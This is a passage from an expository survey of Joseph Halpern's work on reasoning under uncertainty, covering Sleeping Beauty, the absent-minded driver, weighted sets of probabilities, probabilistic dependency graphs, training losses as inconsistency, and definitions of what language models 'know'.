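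The condition matters in medical research. Suppose patients in a drug trial have their blood pressure taken before and after treatment, but some drop out. CAR then means that the drug affected those who dropped out in the same way as those who stayed. Researchers cannot test this from their data alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any distribution of observations is consistent with some distribution over worlds and observations that satisfies CAR. Using CAR therefore requires a judgement about why data are missing. In one real trial, physicians judged that the effect on dropouts was very different.

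Agents often cannot use the larger space. The contestant may not know q. In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier named Judy could not even have listed the possible messages in advance. She is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Before her radio goes dead, headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in Red's Headquarters Company area.

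A common way to handle such messages is to choose the distribution that fits the message and has the smallest relative entropy to the old one. This raises Judy's probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53. Any other odds except 1 to 1 would also raise it, which is strange because the message says nothing about whether she is in Blue territory. Conditioning in a larger space that Halpern had built with Adam Grove leaves the probability at 0.5. Grünwald and Halpern proved that the relative-entropy method almost never agrees with conditioning in the larger space, even for simpler messages about the probabilities of two overlapping events. They add that the method works well when the message gives an average over many outcomes.

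Others have looked for better rules. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) considers a die roll where someone reveals either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random if both are true. After the first message, naive conditioning gives a probability of 1/4 that the roll was 3, but the correct probability is 1/6, because a roll of 3 leads to that message only half the time. The paper proposes update rules for cases where naive conditioning fails and conditioning in the larger space is problematic.

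### Two answers for Sleeping Beauty

Unlike Monty's contestant, Sleeping Beauty does not know what time it is. The experimenters wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget the first awakening. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, first presented in 2004, Halpern describes two ways for her to turn probabilities of runs into probabilities of the moments she considers possible.

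Each of the two runs has probability 1/2. One method, Halpern and Tuttle's approach, splits a run's probability among its awakenings. They did not say how large the shares should be, so the equal shares below are an additional assumption. A second method, which Halpern associates with the philosopher Adam Elga, gives every awakening the full probability of its run and then rescales so that the total is 1.

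| Awakening | Probability of its run | Splitting | Copying and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Splitting therefore gives heads a probability of 1/2, and copying gives it 1/3. The two methods agree whenever all the runs an agent considers possible contain the same number of moments that she cannot tell apart, which is always the case if she knows the time.

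Copying can have extreme results. Suppose the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, but the experimenters wake Beauty 9,900 times if it lands tails. She goes from being 99% sure of heads before the experiment to being 99% sure of tails when she wakes, even though she knew she would wake up either way.

Part of Elga's argument for 1/3 was that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. With splitting, the probability of heads given that it is Monday is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Halpern replied that Elga had confused this probability with the probability of heads after Beauty learns that it is Monday. If the experimenters might tell her the day, the model needs extra runs in which they do. In those runs, once she has heard that it is Monday, splitting also gives heads a probability of 1/2. As in the Monty Hall problem, being told something can change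 a probability differently from conditioning on its being true. Halpern's reply shows that Elga's argument does not establish 1/3, but not that 1/3 is wrong.

### Reflection and betting

Van Fraassen's reflection principle requires an agent's present probability for an event to lie between the lowest and highest probabilities she might give it later. Copying violates this principle, because on Sunday Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 although she knows she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Halpern proved that agents with perfect recall who use splitting always satisfy the principle, suitably stated, and update by conditioning.

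Halpern points out that the two runs used to model Beauty, who seems to lack perfect recall, also describe someone who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing. The two answers still arise for that person, so he attributes them to not knowing the time rather than to the drug. Forgetting causes separate problems. Someone who sees a coin land heads, and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result, violates the principle even if she always knows the date.

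Another of his examples, due to John Collins, involves no forgetting. A prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and each is equally likely to be right. The lights will go out at midnight if a fair coin landed heads. Suppose it is really 11:30 and the lights are on. If the slower clock is right, the faster one reads 12:30. The prisoner can then rule out the case where the faster clock is right and the coin landed heads, because the lights would already be off, so he gives heads a probability of 1/3. If the faster clock is right, neither has reached midnight, so he gives heads 1/2. His probability at 11:30 will therefore be 1/3 or 1/2, with an average of 5/12, although it is 1/2 now. Splitting and copying agree here, because he sees each pair of clock readings at most once in a run. Reflection only just holds, since 1/2 is the top of the range. Halpern explains that the prisoner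 cannot tell when it is 11:30, so he doesn't know which of his later beliefs is his 11:30 belief.

Betting arguments do not decide between the two answers for Beauty. Christopher Hitchcock had described bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin landed tails. At each awakening she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 if it landed heads. Each bet looks fair to her. But she ends up $5 worse off either way, because she loses $15 and gains $10 if the coin lands heads, and gains $15 but loses $10 twice if it lands tails.

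Halpern produced a similar set of bets against 1/3. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin landed heads. At each awakening she accepts a $20 bet that returns $30 if it landed tails, but the experimenters settle it only once, at the end. If the coin lands heads, she gains $15 and loses $20. If it lands tails, she loses $15 and gains $10. Either way, she again loses $5. In both cases she could avoid the loss by allowing for how often she will face the bet and how often it counts. The bets therefore seem to test whether she tracks her bets correctly more than which probability she should have.

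### The absent-minded driver

Decisions raise the same problem. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, respond to critics of a puzzle they had introduced. A man driving home from a bar has to take the second exit from a highway. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

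Suppose he plans to continue with probability p whenever he reaches an exit. His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p = 2/3. He then exits with probability 1/3 and expects 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second with probability 2/3. If he counts each arrival separately, as copying does, he gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He then looks for the best p to use from here on, which means maximising

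3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The answer is now p = 1/3. He wants to abandon his plan, though he has learned nothing unexpected and his aims have not changed.

Grove and Halpern (1997) reply in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* that in such cases the value of a game is not well defined for someone in the middle of it. The driver's calculation counts a trip twice if it passes both exits. If he instead counts every trip once, as splitting does, and assumes that p applies throughout the trip, the value is again 4p − 3p², and he keeps to his plan.

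Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, also deny that there is a paradox, but for another reason. The driver at an exit controls only what he does there. If he is 3/5 sure that this is the first exit, and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other, then exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan. This reply seems more informative because it works even if he counts each arrival. On their account, the mistake is to let one decision change what he does at both exits while his beliefs still depend on the old plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), they accept that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change without new information, which the reflection principle would rule out for Beauty.

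Game theorists still study the case. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares two notions of a plan that a player has no reason to abandon. The two are the same unless she is absent-minded, in which case they depend on how she forms beliefs about where she is. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) distinguishes the driver's story from attempts to model it, and finds nothing in the story itself that contradicts classical decision theory.

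Forgetting can also be a choice. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies players whose utility is reduced by the computation they do, so they may rationally choose not to remember something. A player's strategy can be judged by whether it was best when she committed to it, or by whether she would change it if she reconsidered during the game. These standards can conflict when players forget, but Halpern and Pass show that under natural assumptions they agree if using memory reduces utility.

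### Sets of probabilities

So far every agent has had a single prior probability over runs. For many questions, such as how likely someone is to get cancer if they eat fries at every meal, even experts would not agree on one. An agent can instead represent uncertainty by a set of probability measures. The usual way to update the set is to drop the measures that gave the new information probability 0 and condition the rest on that information.

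*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows how conditioning each distribution in a set can make an agent less certain. In a medical version of their example, a doctor knows that two thirds of her patients have flu and the rest have a cold. She also has a test, but she doesn't know how its results relate to flu. Her set contains every joint distribution of test results and illnesses in which flu has probability 2/3. After she sees a positive result, the probability of flu can be anything from 0 to 1, because in some of these distributions every patient who tests positive has flu, and in others none does. A negative result has the same effect. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

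Dilation is awkward for an agent who guards against the worst case. Suppose the doctor has to name the illness and wants to minimize her worst-case chance of error. Before the test, her best plan is to say "flu" whatever the result, which is wrong one time in three. After the test, "flu" is certain to be wrong in the worst case, and so is "cold", so her best option is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. She can predict all this before she sees the result.

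Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining that the doctor plays against a bookie who picks a distribution from her set. If he must pick before the test result is known, she should ignore the result, whether she decides before or after seeing it. If he can pick after seeing the result, she should condition on it and toss the coin. As in Halpern and Tuttle's work, the right answer depends on what the opponent knows. A real doctor has no such opponent, and the result cannot change how the illness and the test are related, so ignoring a test she cannot interpret seems right.

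They also give a condition under which conditioning is safe. A new measure can be built by taking the probabilities of the test results from one measure in the set and, for each result, the probabilities of the illnesses given that result from the same measure or a different one in the set. If every measure built this way is also in the set, the set is "rectangular", and conditioning gives a plan that was optimal beforehand. The doctor's set is not rectangular, because some of these combinations would change the overall rate of flu.

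### Weighted sets and regret

Sets of measures can also prevent an agent from learning. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) describe a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, either one cupcake is broken or ten are. The robot has one measure for each hypothesis. A passer-by then tells it that the first 100 cupcakes are good. This is evidence for one broken cupcake, but after conditioning, the first measure still assigns probability 1 to one broken cupcake and the second still assigns probability 1 to ten. The same would be true if the first 990 were good.

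Halpern and Leung's solution, first published in a 2012 conference paper, gives each measure a weight between 0 and 1, with the highest weight always equal to 1. After new information, the agent conditions each measure, multiplies its weight by the information's prior probability under that measure, and rescales the weights. The first 100 cupcakes are good with probability 0.9 if one is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. If both weights start at 1, the second falls to about 0.35/0.9, or 0.39.

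The robot chooses an action using regret, the difference between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. For each action, it calculates the expected regret under each measure and multiplies it by that measure's weight. It then picks the action whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. Halpern and Leung call this rule minimax weighted expected regret. Suppose the robot can either continue or go back for new cupcakes.

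| Action | Payoff (regret) if one is broken | Payoff (regret) if ten are broken | Largest weighted regret at first | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 (0) | −10,000 (10,000) | 10,000 | About 3,900 |
| Go back | 0 (10,000) | 0 (0) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At first the actions tie, but after the news the robot continues. A robot that compared worst-case expected payoffs without weights would go back before and after the news, and even after hearing that 990 cupcakes were good.

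With these two actions, an agent that gave each hypothesis probability 1/2 and maximised expected utility would make the same choices. The rules differ when there is a third action. Suppose the robot can open the box and count before deciding, which yields 5,001 if one cupcake is broken and −4,999 if ten are. Counting has a regret of 4,999 either way. An expected-utility maximiser would count only if the probability of each hypothesis was almost exactly 1/2. Under Halpern and Leung's rule, the robot prefers to count until the second weight falls below about 0.5, which happens once it knows that about 75 cupcakes are good. This caution seems reasonable for an agent that began with no idea how high the stairs were.

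Weights also solve the problem that Halpern had credited to Walley, in which a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.01. After one head, the weight of the 0.01 measure falls to about 0.01, so the agent acts almost as if heads were 99% likely on the next toss. If the same measure generates all the observations, the weights of the others eventually shrink to 0, and the rule becomes expected utility maximisation. This way of updating is inappropriate if someone may swap the coin between tosses.

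A drawback of minimizing regret is that an option the agent rejects can change its ranking of the others, which never happens under expected utility. Suppose the robot, with both weights still at 1, can also choose a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing. The largest regret is then 10,000 for continuing and 14,999 for counting, so the robot switches from counting to continuing, although it does not take the gamble.

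Someone who minimizes regret may also abandon her plan partway through. Halpern and Leung imagine a diner who is allergic to either basil or MSG but does not know which. All the Italian dishes contain basil, and the Chinese stir-fry contains MSG but the plain rice does not. Her plan with the least regret is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice. Once she is there, Italian food is no longer an option, so she stops comparing the other dishes with it. The stir-fry now has a regret of 2 and the rice 3, so she orders the stir-fry. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton had shown that essentially every alternative to expected utility has this kind of problem. A diner who foresees it can rule out plans she will not carry out, and here she would choose the Italian restaurant.

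*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) separates the acts an agent is choosing among from the acts she uses to measure regret. If the diner kept counting the Italian dishes, she would stick to her rice, but her choice would depend on meals she could no longer order.

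## From 2020: inconsistent beliefs and probabilistic dependency graphs

Each probability measure in Halpern and Leung's weighted sets is internally consistent, but an agent's information often contains conflicts, such as two studies that report different rates of the same disease. Oliver Richardson, then Halpern's doctoral student at Cornell, worked with him on a model in which an agent can hold conflicting beliefs at once and quantify how badly they conflict.

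### A conflict that a Bayesian network cannot state

Richardson and Halpern (2020), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, describe a traveller called Grok visiting a neighbouring district. From her reading, she gives probability 0.95 to guns being illegal there. After talking to some locals, she gives probability 0.1 to "floomps" being illegal. Later she comes to think "floomp" is probably another word for gun. She now gives probability 0.92 to guns having the same legal status as floomps, whether floomps are legal or illegal.

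No probability distribution fits all three beliefs. The second and third imply that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.16, not 0.95. Grok cannot represent this conflict in a Bayesian network, which has only one table for each variable. If she draws an arrow from floomps to guns, the table for guns must list the probability that guns are illegal if floomps are legal and if they are not, which leaves no place for the 0.95.

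A probabilistic dependency graph has its tables on the arrows instead of the variables. It consists of:

- a node for each variable;
- arrows, where an arrow L from X to Y has a table p_L(Y | X) that gives the probabilities of Y's values for each value of X;
- a weight β_L for each arrow, which is the agent's confidence in the table;
- a second weight α_L for each arrow, which is her confidence that Y depends on X alone.

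The arrow for an unconditional probability, such as 0.95, starts at a dummy variable with only one value. Several arrows may point to the same variable, so Grok can keep her first two arrows and add a third. If she changes her mind, she can delete the third, whereas an agent who has conditioned on something cannot recover her old beliefs from her new ones. Two people can also combine their graphs by putting all their arrows together.

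### How badly the beliefs conflict

The score uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a distribution μ is from another distribution p:

D(μ ‖ p) = Σ μ(w) ln(μ(w)/p(w)).

It is 0 if the two are the same and positive otherwise. For a joint distribution μ over all the variables, Richardson and Halpern define the incompatibility with the graph as

Inc(μ) = Σ_L β_L × (the average of D(μ(Y | x) ‖ p_L(Y | x)) over the values x of X, weighted by μ).

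The graph's inconsistency is the lowest incompatibility that any joint distribution has with it. If all the β weights are positive, the inconsistency is 0 exactly when some joint distribution agrees with every table.

Suppose one source gives an event probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, with weights r and s. The best compromise is the m that minimises r D(m ‖ 0.5) + s D(m ‖ 0.9). Setting the derivative to zero gives

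(r + s) ln(m/(1 − m)) = r ln(0.5/0.5) + s ln(0.9/0.1).

So the compromise's log odds are the weighted average of the sources' log odds. The sources give odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. With equal weights, the compromise has odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

| Weight of the source that gives 0.5 | Weight of the source that gives 0.9 | Best compromise | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.223 |
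| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.446 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.305 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.368 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.5 | 0.511 |

The compromise depends only on the ratio of the weights, but doubling both weights doubles the inconsistency. Inconsistency scores can therefore be compared only between graphs whose weights are on the same scale.

Grok's case works the same way, because her beliefs amount to giving guns being illegal a probability of both 0.16 and 0.95. With all weights equal to 1, the best compromise gives probability 0.66 to guns being illegal and 0.37 to floomps being illegal. The inconsistency is 1.02, more than four times that of the two sources.

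### What the arrows leave undetermined

Often many distributions fit the tables equally well. If there are no arrows, for instance, every distribution has incompatibility 0. Richardson and Halpern therefore add a second score, the information deficiency:

IDef(μ) = Σ_L α_L H_μ(Y | X) − H(μ).

H(μ) is the entropy of μ, the information needed to specify a complete world. H_μ(Y | X) is the information needed to specify Y once X is known. A lower score means a better fit. With no arrows, the score is −H(μ), which favours the distribution that spreads probability most evenly. With one arrow from X to Y and α = 1, it is −H(X), which favours an even spread over the values of X. With arrows in both directions, it favours distributions where X and Y determine each other.

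The overall score is Inc(μ) + γ IDef(μ), where γ sets how much the structure of the graph matters compared with the tables. As γ shrinks to 0, the structure only breaks ties, and exactly one distribution remains. If every α is 0, this is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the tables best, much like the one the random-worlds method led to. If a Bayesian network is converted into a graph of this kind with every α equal to 1, the network's own distribution has the best score for any positive β and γ.

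The choice of γ matters when two sources agree. Suppose both give an event probability 0.7. As γ shrinks to 0, the answer is 0.7. With γ = 1, the graph behaves like a factor graph, an older type of model that multiplies its tables together, and the answer is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Richardson and Halpern count 0.7 as the right answer, which it is if both sources rely on the same study. But if they have independent evidence, their agreement should raise the probability above 0.7, just as the random-worlds method combined two figures of 80% into 94% for Nixon. Two arrows alone do not show whether the evidence is independent.

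### Training losses as inconsistency

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting it to minimise a number called a loss. Designers often choose among the many possible losses by habit or by trial and error. Richardson (2022) proved in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* that many standard losses equal the inconsistency of a graph that describes the situation.

In the simplest case, a model p gives an outcome x probability p(x), and the agent has observed x with certainty. Any distribution with a finite score must then give x probability 1, and its divergence from p is ln(1/p(x)), the surprisal of x.

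If the agent has unlimited confidence in a whole dataset, the joint distribution must match the data. The inconsistency is then the relative entropy between the data and the model, which equals the cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of the data. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so minimising the inconsistency is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. For example, if a coin landed heads in three of four tosses and the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.693, the entropy of the data is 0.562 and the inconsistency is 0.131.

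The variational bound is for models p(x, z) with a hidden variable z. A designer would like to minimise −ln p(x), but this requires a sum over all values of z, which may be far too many. The usual remedy is to introduce a simpler distribution q over z and minimise

Σ_z q(z) ln(q(z)/p(x, z)),

which is the negative of the bound. In Richardson's derivation, the graph first contains only the model and the observation x, and its inconsistency is −ln p(x). We then add an arrow for q with unlimited confidence. The joint distribution now has to give x probability 1 and distribute z according to q, so its divergence from the model is exactly the sum above. Adding an arrow can never lower the inconsistency, because it adds a term that is at least 0 to every distribution's score. The sum is therefore never less than −ln p(x), which is why people call it a bound.

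Suppose a doctor's model gives "fever and flu" probability 0.4 and "fever and cold" 0.1, and her patient has a fever. The inconsistency is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If she adds a distribution q that gives flu and cold 0.5 each, the inconsistency rises to 0.916. If q instead gives flu 0.8 and cold 0.2, the correct probabilities given the fever, it stays at 0.693.

Designers often add a penalty, called a regulariser, for complicated parameter values. In the graph, this penalty comes from a prior distribution over the parameters, and its strength is the weight β, which represents confidence in that prior.

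Describing the situation first can also help a designer choose a loss. Richardson considers a designer who trains a predictor on partly corrupted data and on a simulation. Mixing the two into one dataset treats them as unrelated, so neither can correct errors in the other. Weighting each data point by the probability that the simulation gives it leads to overconfidence. If the data and the simulation both give an outcome a probability of 0.7, the predictor learns 0.84. A graph with finite confidence in both sources gives a loss for which the best predictor assigns 0.7.

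Still, a loss can equal some inconsistency without being a good loss. Richardson found that one can obtain almost any loss by adding a suitable artificial arrow and placing unlimited confidence in some of the other beliefs. But the translation does make the assumptions behind a loss visible. Someone who trains with cross-entropy, for instance, is treating the data as beyond doubt.

### The cost of inference

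At first, nobody had a practical way to use these graphs to answer questions such as "how likely is Y, given X?" Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023) gave the first practical algorithm in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*. It turns the question into a convex optimisation problem, in which any local minimum is also a global one, and passes it to a commercial solver.

The time this takes depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. A graph has treewidth at most T if one can arrange its variables in a tree of overlapping clusters, each with at most T + 1 variables. For N variables with V values each and A arrows, the time grows at most roughly like

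(N + A)⁴ × V^(4(T+1)).

If each variable has two values, the second factor is 256 for treewidth 1 and about a million for treewidth 4. For a fixed treewidth, the time is polynomial. The guarantee holds as γ shrinks to 0 and for values of γ small enough that γα_L is never more than β_L.

Without a limit on treewidth, even deciding whether any distribution fits all the tables is NP-hard, and calculating the inconsistency is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Richardson and colleagues proved that calculating inconsistency and answering questions are essentially the same problem. To find the probability of an event, one can add an arrow with a guess and search for the guess that makes the inconsistency lowest, which is the correct one. Each comparison between two guesses rules out at least a quarter of the remaining range, so about 25 comparisons give the answer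 to within 0.001.

They tested the algorithm on 300 random graphs with 5 to 9 variables and 7 to 14 arrows. They compared it with Adam and L-BFGS, two general-purpose optimisers, keeping the best result from several settings of each. The convex solver was much more accurate, and it was faster on small graphs, but it needed much more memory. Its advantage was greater in a second test on graphs with 8 to 32 variables and treewidths of 1 to 4. The second test overstates this advantage, because the penalty meant to keep the other optimisers' clusters consistent with each other was too weak, and correcting their answers afterwards undid much of the optimisation.

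On ordinary Bayesian networks, the standard method, belief propagation, was much faster than the new algorithm and at least as accurate. The new algorithm could handle all the small networks in a public collection but only some of the medium-sized ones. For a fixed treewidth, doubling the size of a network roughly doubles the running time of the best methods for Bayesian networks, but can multiply the new algorithm's by 16. So there is little reason to use it unless the information might conflict.

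### Confidence in what one learns

The β weights express trust, which Richardson (2025) distinguishes from probability in *Learning with Confidence*. If an unreliable source tells us something we already believe, we have little confidence in the report but still give the statement a high probability.

One way to learn φ with confidence α is to move part of the way towards conditioning on it:

new P = (1 − α) × old P + α × (old P conditioned on φ).

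With α = 0 nothing changes, and α = 1 is ordinary conditioning. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.2 and hears a forecast of rain that she trusts to degree 0.5. Her probability rises to 0.6. A second, independent forecast that she trusts equally raises it to 0.8, the same result as if she had heard only one forecast and trusted it to degree 0.75. In general, confidences s and s′ combine to s + s′ − ss′, so they add when measured as t = −ln(1 − s).

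Richardson proposed axioms for this kind of learning. For example, an update with zero confidence changes nothing, and a high-confidence update can start with a lower-confidence one. He proved that any confidence scale that forms a continuum and obeys the axioms can be translated into an additive one, in which the confidences of successive updates add up. The number of times a neural network trains on an example is an additive measure of confidence. Duplicates in a dataset therefore raise the confidence in an example, even if no one intended it. Bayes' rule is also a special case, in which the order of the observations makes no difference.

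In *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), including Richardson and Yoshua Bengio, turn the reduction of inconsistency into a general learning procedure. An agent repeatedly focuses on part of a graph and adjusts the parameters it controls there to reduce the conflict. For example, the doctor could adjust q to fit her model, then adjust the model to fit q and her patients' symptoms, and repeat. This is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. Samiei and colleagues show that their procedure also covers belief propagation and adversarial training, and they test it on artificially generated graphs.

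Attending to one part at a time is risky, because an agent that fully resolved its conflict with one source before turning to the other would swing between 0.5 and 0.9 and never reach 0.75.

### Where the weights come from

The two sources can support any answer from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the weights the agent chooses. Halpern and Leung's robot adjusted each measure's weight according to how well that measure predicted the evidence. Richardson and Halpern's graphs have no such rule, and the default of setting every β to 1 is only a convention.

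Statistics sometimes provides an answer. If an agent's estimate of a position has variance 4 and an unbiased sensor's independent error has variance 1, the estimate with the least expected error moves 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the way towards the sensor's reading. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, uses this rule. But Richardson points out that accuracy is not always what matters. Someone who trains a program to screen job applications, and wants hiring to become less discriminatory, should place little confidence in records of past hiring decisions, even if they are perfectly accurate. He leaves open how to choose the weights in general.

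### When reducing inconsistency is the wrong aim

An agent can always lower its inconsistency by deleting beliefs or reducing its confidence in them, and an agent with no beliefs would be perfectly consistent. So reducing inconsistency is a sensible aim only if something else determines which beliefs the agent may give up.

A distribution can also avoid a conflict by making the situation where it arises improbable. In another of Richardson and Halpern's examples, a study finds that 10% of people who use tanning beds get cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. Grok's mother estimates 15% and 2%. With all weights equal to 1, the conflict is about 0.006 for users and 0.002 for everyone else. If the graph contains nothing about how many people use tanning beds, the distribution with the lowest incompatibility is one in which nobody does. The agent can prevent this by adding an arrow for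 the proportion of users, but she must have enough confidence in it.

Sometimes the best response to a conflict is to leave it unresolved for a while. In his thesis, *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, Richardson (2024) asks whether a rational agent has to resolve conflicts immediately. Grok's case suggests not. If she has confused two definitions of "gun", her compromise of 0.66 is not a meaningful estimate, and she would do better to look up the law. A high inconsistency score is useful here as a warning of a problem that the compromise would hide.

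Richardson and Halpern suggested using the graphs in this way on a larger scale. If two researchers train models on datasets with different racial compositions, a combined graph could show where the models disagree, so people can review those cases. They also warned that people might draw conclusions from a graph before resolving its conflicts, and that those conclusions could be biased.

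## 2024 to 2026: applying the theory to language models

A probabilistic dependency graph shows its agent's beliefs on its arrows, but a large language model has no such explicit record. It is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time and stores what it learned in training in billions of numbers called weights. People still say that these models "know" and "believe" things, and Halpern's work offers two ways to make such statements precise. External ascription depends only on the information in an agent's local state, while algorithmic knowledge depends on the answers the agent gives.

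### What "the model knows" could mean

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) adopts external ascription for AI agents. Each agent has a "view", which depends on its complete history of interaction, and it knows a fact if the fact holds whenever it has that view. The published definition doesn't specify what a language model's view contains or which histories to compare, so any conclusions about the effects of those choices are inferences that go beyond it.

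Suppose every history is set in the actual world and contains the same trained model. Berlin is the capital of Germany in all of them, so the model knows this. But a network with random weights would know it too, since any agent knows what is true at every point. To distinguish the two, we have to include histories where Germany kept Bonn as its capital and the training texts reflect that. These texts would almost certainly have produced different weights. If the local state includes the weights, the trained model's state occurs only where Berlin is the capital, so the model knows that Berlin is the capital. The random network doesn't know this, because its weights would be the same either way. If we also allow histories where all the training texts are wrong about the capital, the trained model loses this knowledge, just as a sender can't know its message arrived if the network might forge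 acknowledgements.

A model knows far more in this sense than it can use. Almost any change to the training texts would alter the weights slightly, so the model "knows" nearly everything about those texts, including sentences it could never reproduce. The definition is more useful for identifying what a model cannot do. If a genuine invoice and a perfect forgery put the model in the same state, it cannot tell them apart by reasoning further.

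On the algorithmic definition, a model knows φ if it answers "yes" when asked about φ. One would normally also require soundness, meaning that the model answers "yes" only to true statements, because otherwise a model that said yes to everything would know everything. But a language model may not have a single answer to a question. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

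Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) report a similar problem in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They had 24 models write and check formal proofs. The models often wrote a faulty proof step and then rejected the same step when given it alone. So before asking whether a model algorithmically knows φ, we have to specify the wording, the context and the method of choosing among its possible answers.

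### Definitions from philosophy

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing a statement if its confidence in the statement is high compared with the alternatives.

- **True belief.** The statement is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it.
- **Justified true belief.** The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for its answer, such as a link to the training data.
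- **Primitive knowledge.** The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank", a component from which one could extract everything it knows. Fierro and colleagues were not aware of anyone who had found one.
- **Intellectual virtue.** The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth.
- **Prediction.** The model probably has true beliefs about the statement and about its relevant consequences. If it knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, for example, it should also know that he lives in Miami.

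In a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions and disagreed about when a model can be said to know something.

The first definition brings back logical omniscience. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, so neither people nor machines could know the axioms. Most tests of what models "know" ignore this condition and only have the model fill in a blank in a sentence. The last definition seems the most practical because it covers only relevant consequences, though someone has to decide which ones are relevant. Unlike external ascription, none of the five definitions requires a comparison with histories in which the statement is false.

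Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) come closer to Halpern's approach in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds. They call a model's output sound if a well-informed person could draw every proposition in it from reliable content. Any proposition that fails this test is a hallucination, even if it is true.

Floridi and colleagues' treatment of ambiguous prompts closely resembles the definition of knowledge. If one person in Oxford and another in Ithaca both type "When does the library close tonight?", the model receives the same text, so its answer is safe only if it is sound in both situations. The prompt corresponds to the local state, and the situations that could lead to it correspond to the possible worlds. However, Floridi and colleagues compare the output with what a well-informed person could conclude, not with the facts. They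 do not infer that models understand anything. In their view, a model has no direct access to the world and relies on content to which people have already given meaning.

### Muddy children with partial views

Other researchers test whether models can reason about what someone else knows. A good score on a familiar puzzle is hard to interpret, because the puzzle may have been in the model's training data. *MindGames* (2023) tried to avoid this problem by generating new puzzles from dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of announcements and other events that change what agents know.

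In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) went further by varying both the story and the logic of the muddy children puzzle. Three of their seven stories are well known. The four new ones include one about gymnasts who each know whether the others reached an Olympic final. In half the puzzles, everyone sees everyone else, and a simple formula gives the answer. If the father announces that at least q children are muddy and k of them are, the muddy children know they are muddy in round k − q + 1, and the others know they are clean one round later. In the other half, each character sees only a random selection of the others, so the formula no longer works.

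For example, suppose the father tells Alice, Bob and Carol that at least two of them are muddy. Alice can see only Bob, Bob can see only Carol, and Carol can see only Alice. Only Alice and Bob are muddy. Bob sees that Carol is clean, so he knows at once that he is muddy. Alice sees that Bob is muddy, so she can't yet tell whether she is muddy too, although the formula implies that she should know in the first round. She can work it out in the second round because only Bob knew in the first. If all three were muddy, nobody would have known, and if Alice were clean, only Carol would have known.

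The solver that marks the answers rules out worlds in the same way. The puzzles with partial views have ten characters, at least eight of whom have the property, so the solver has only 56 worlds to check.

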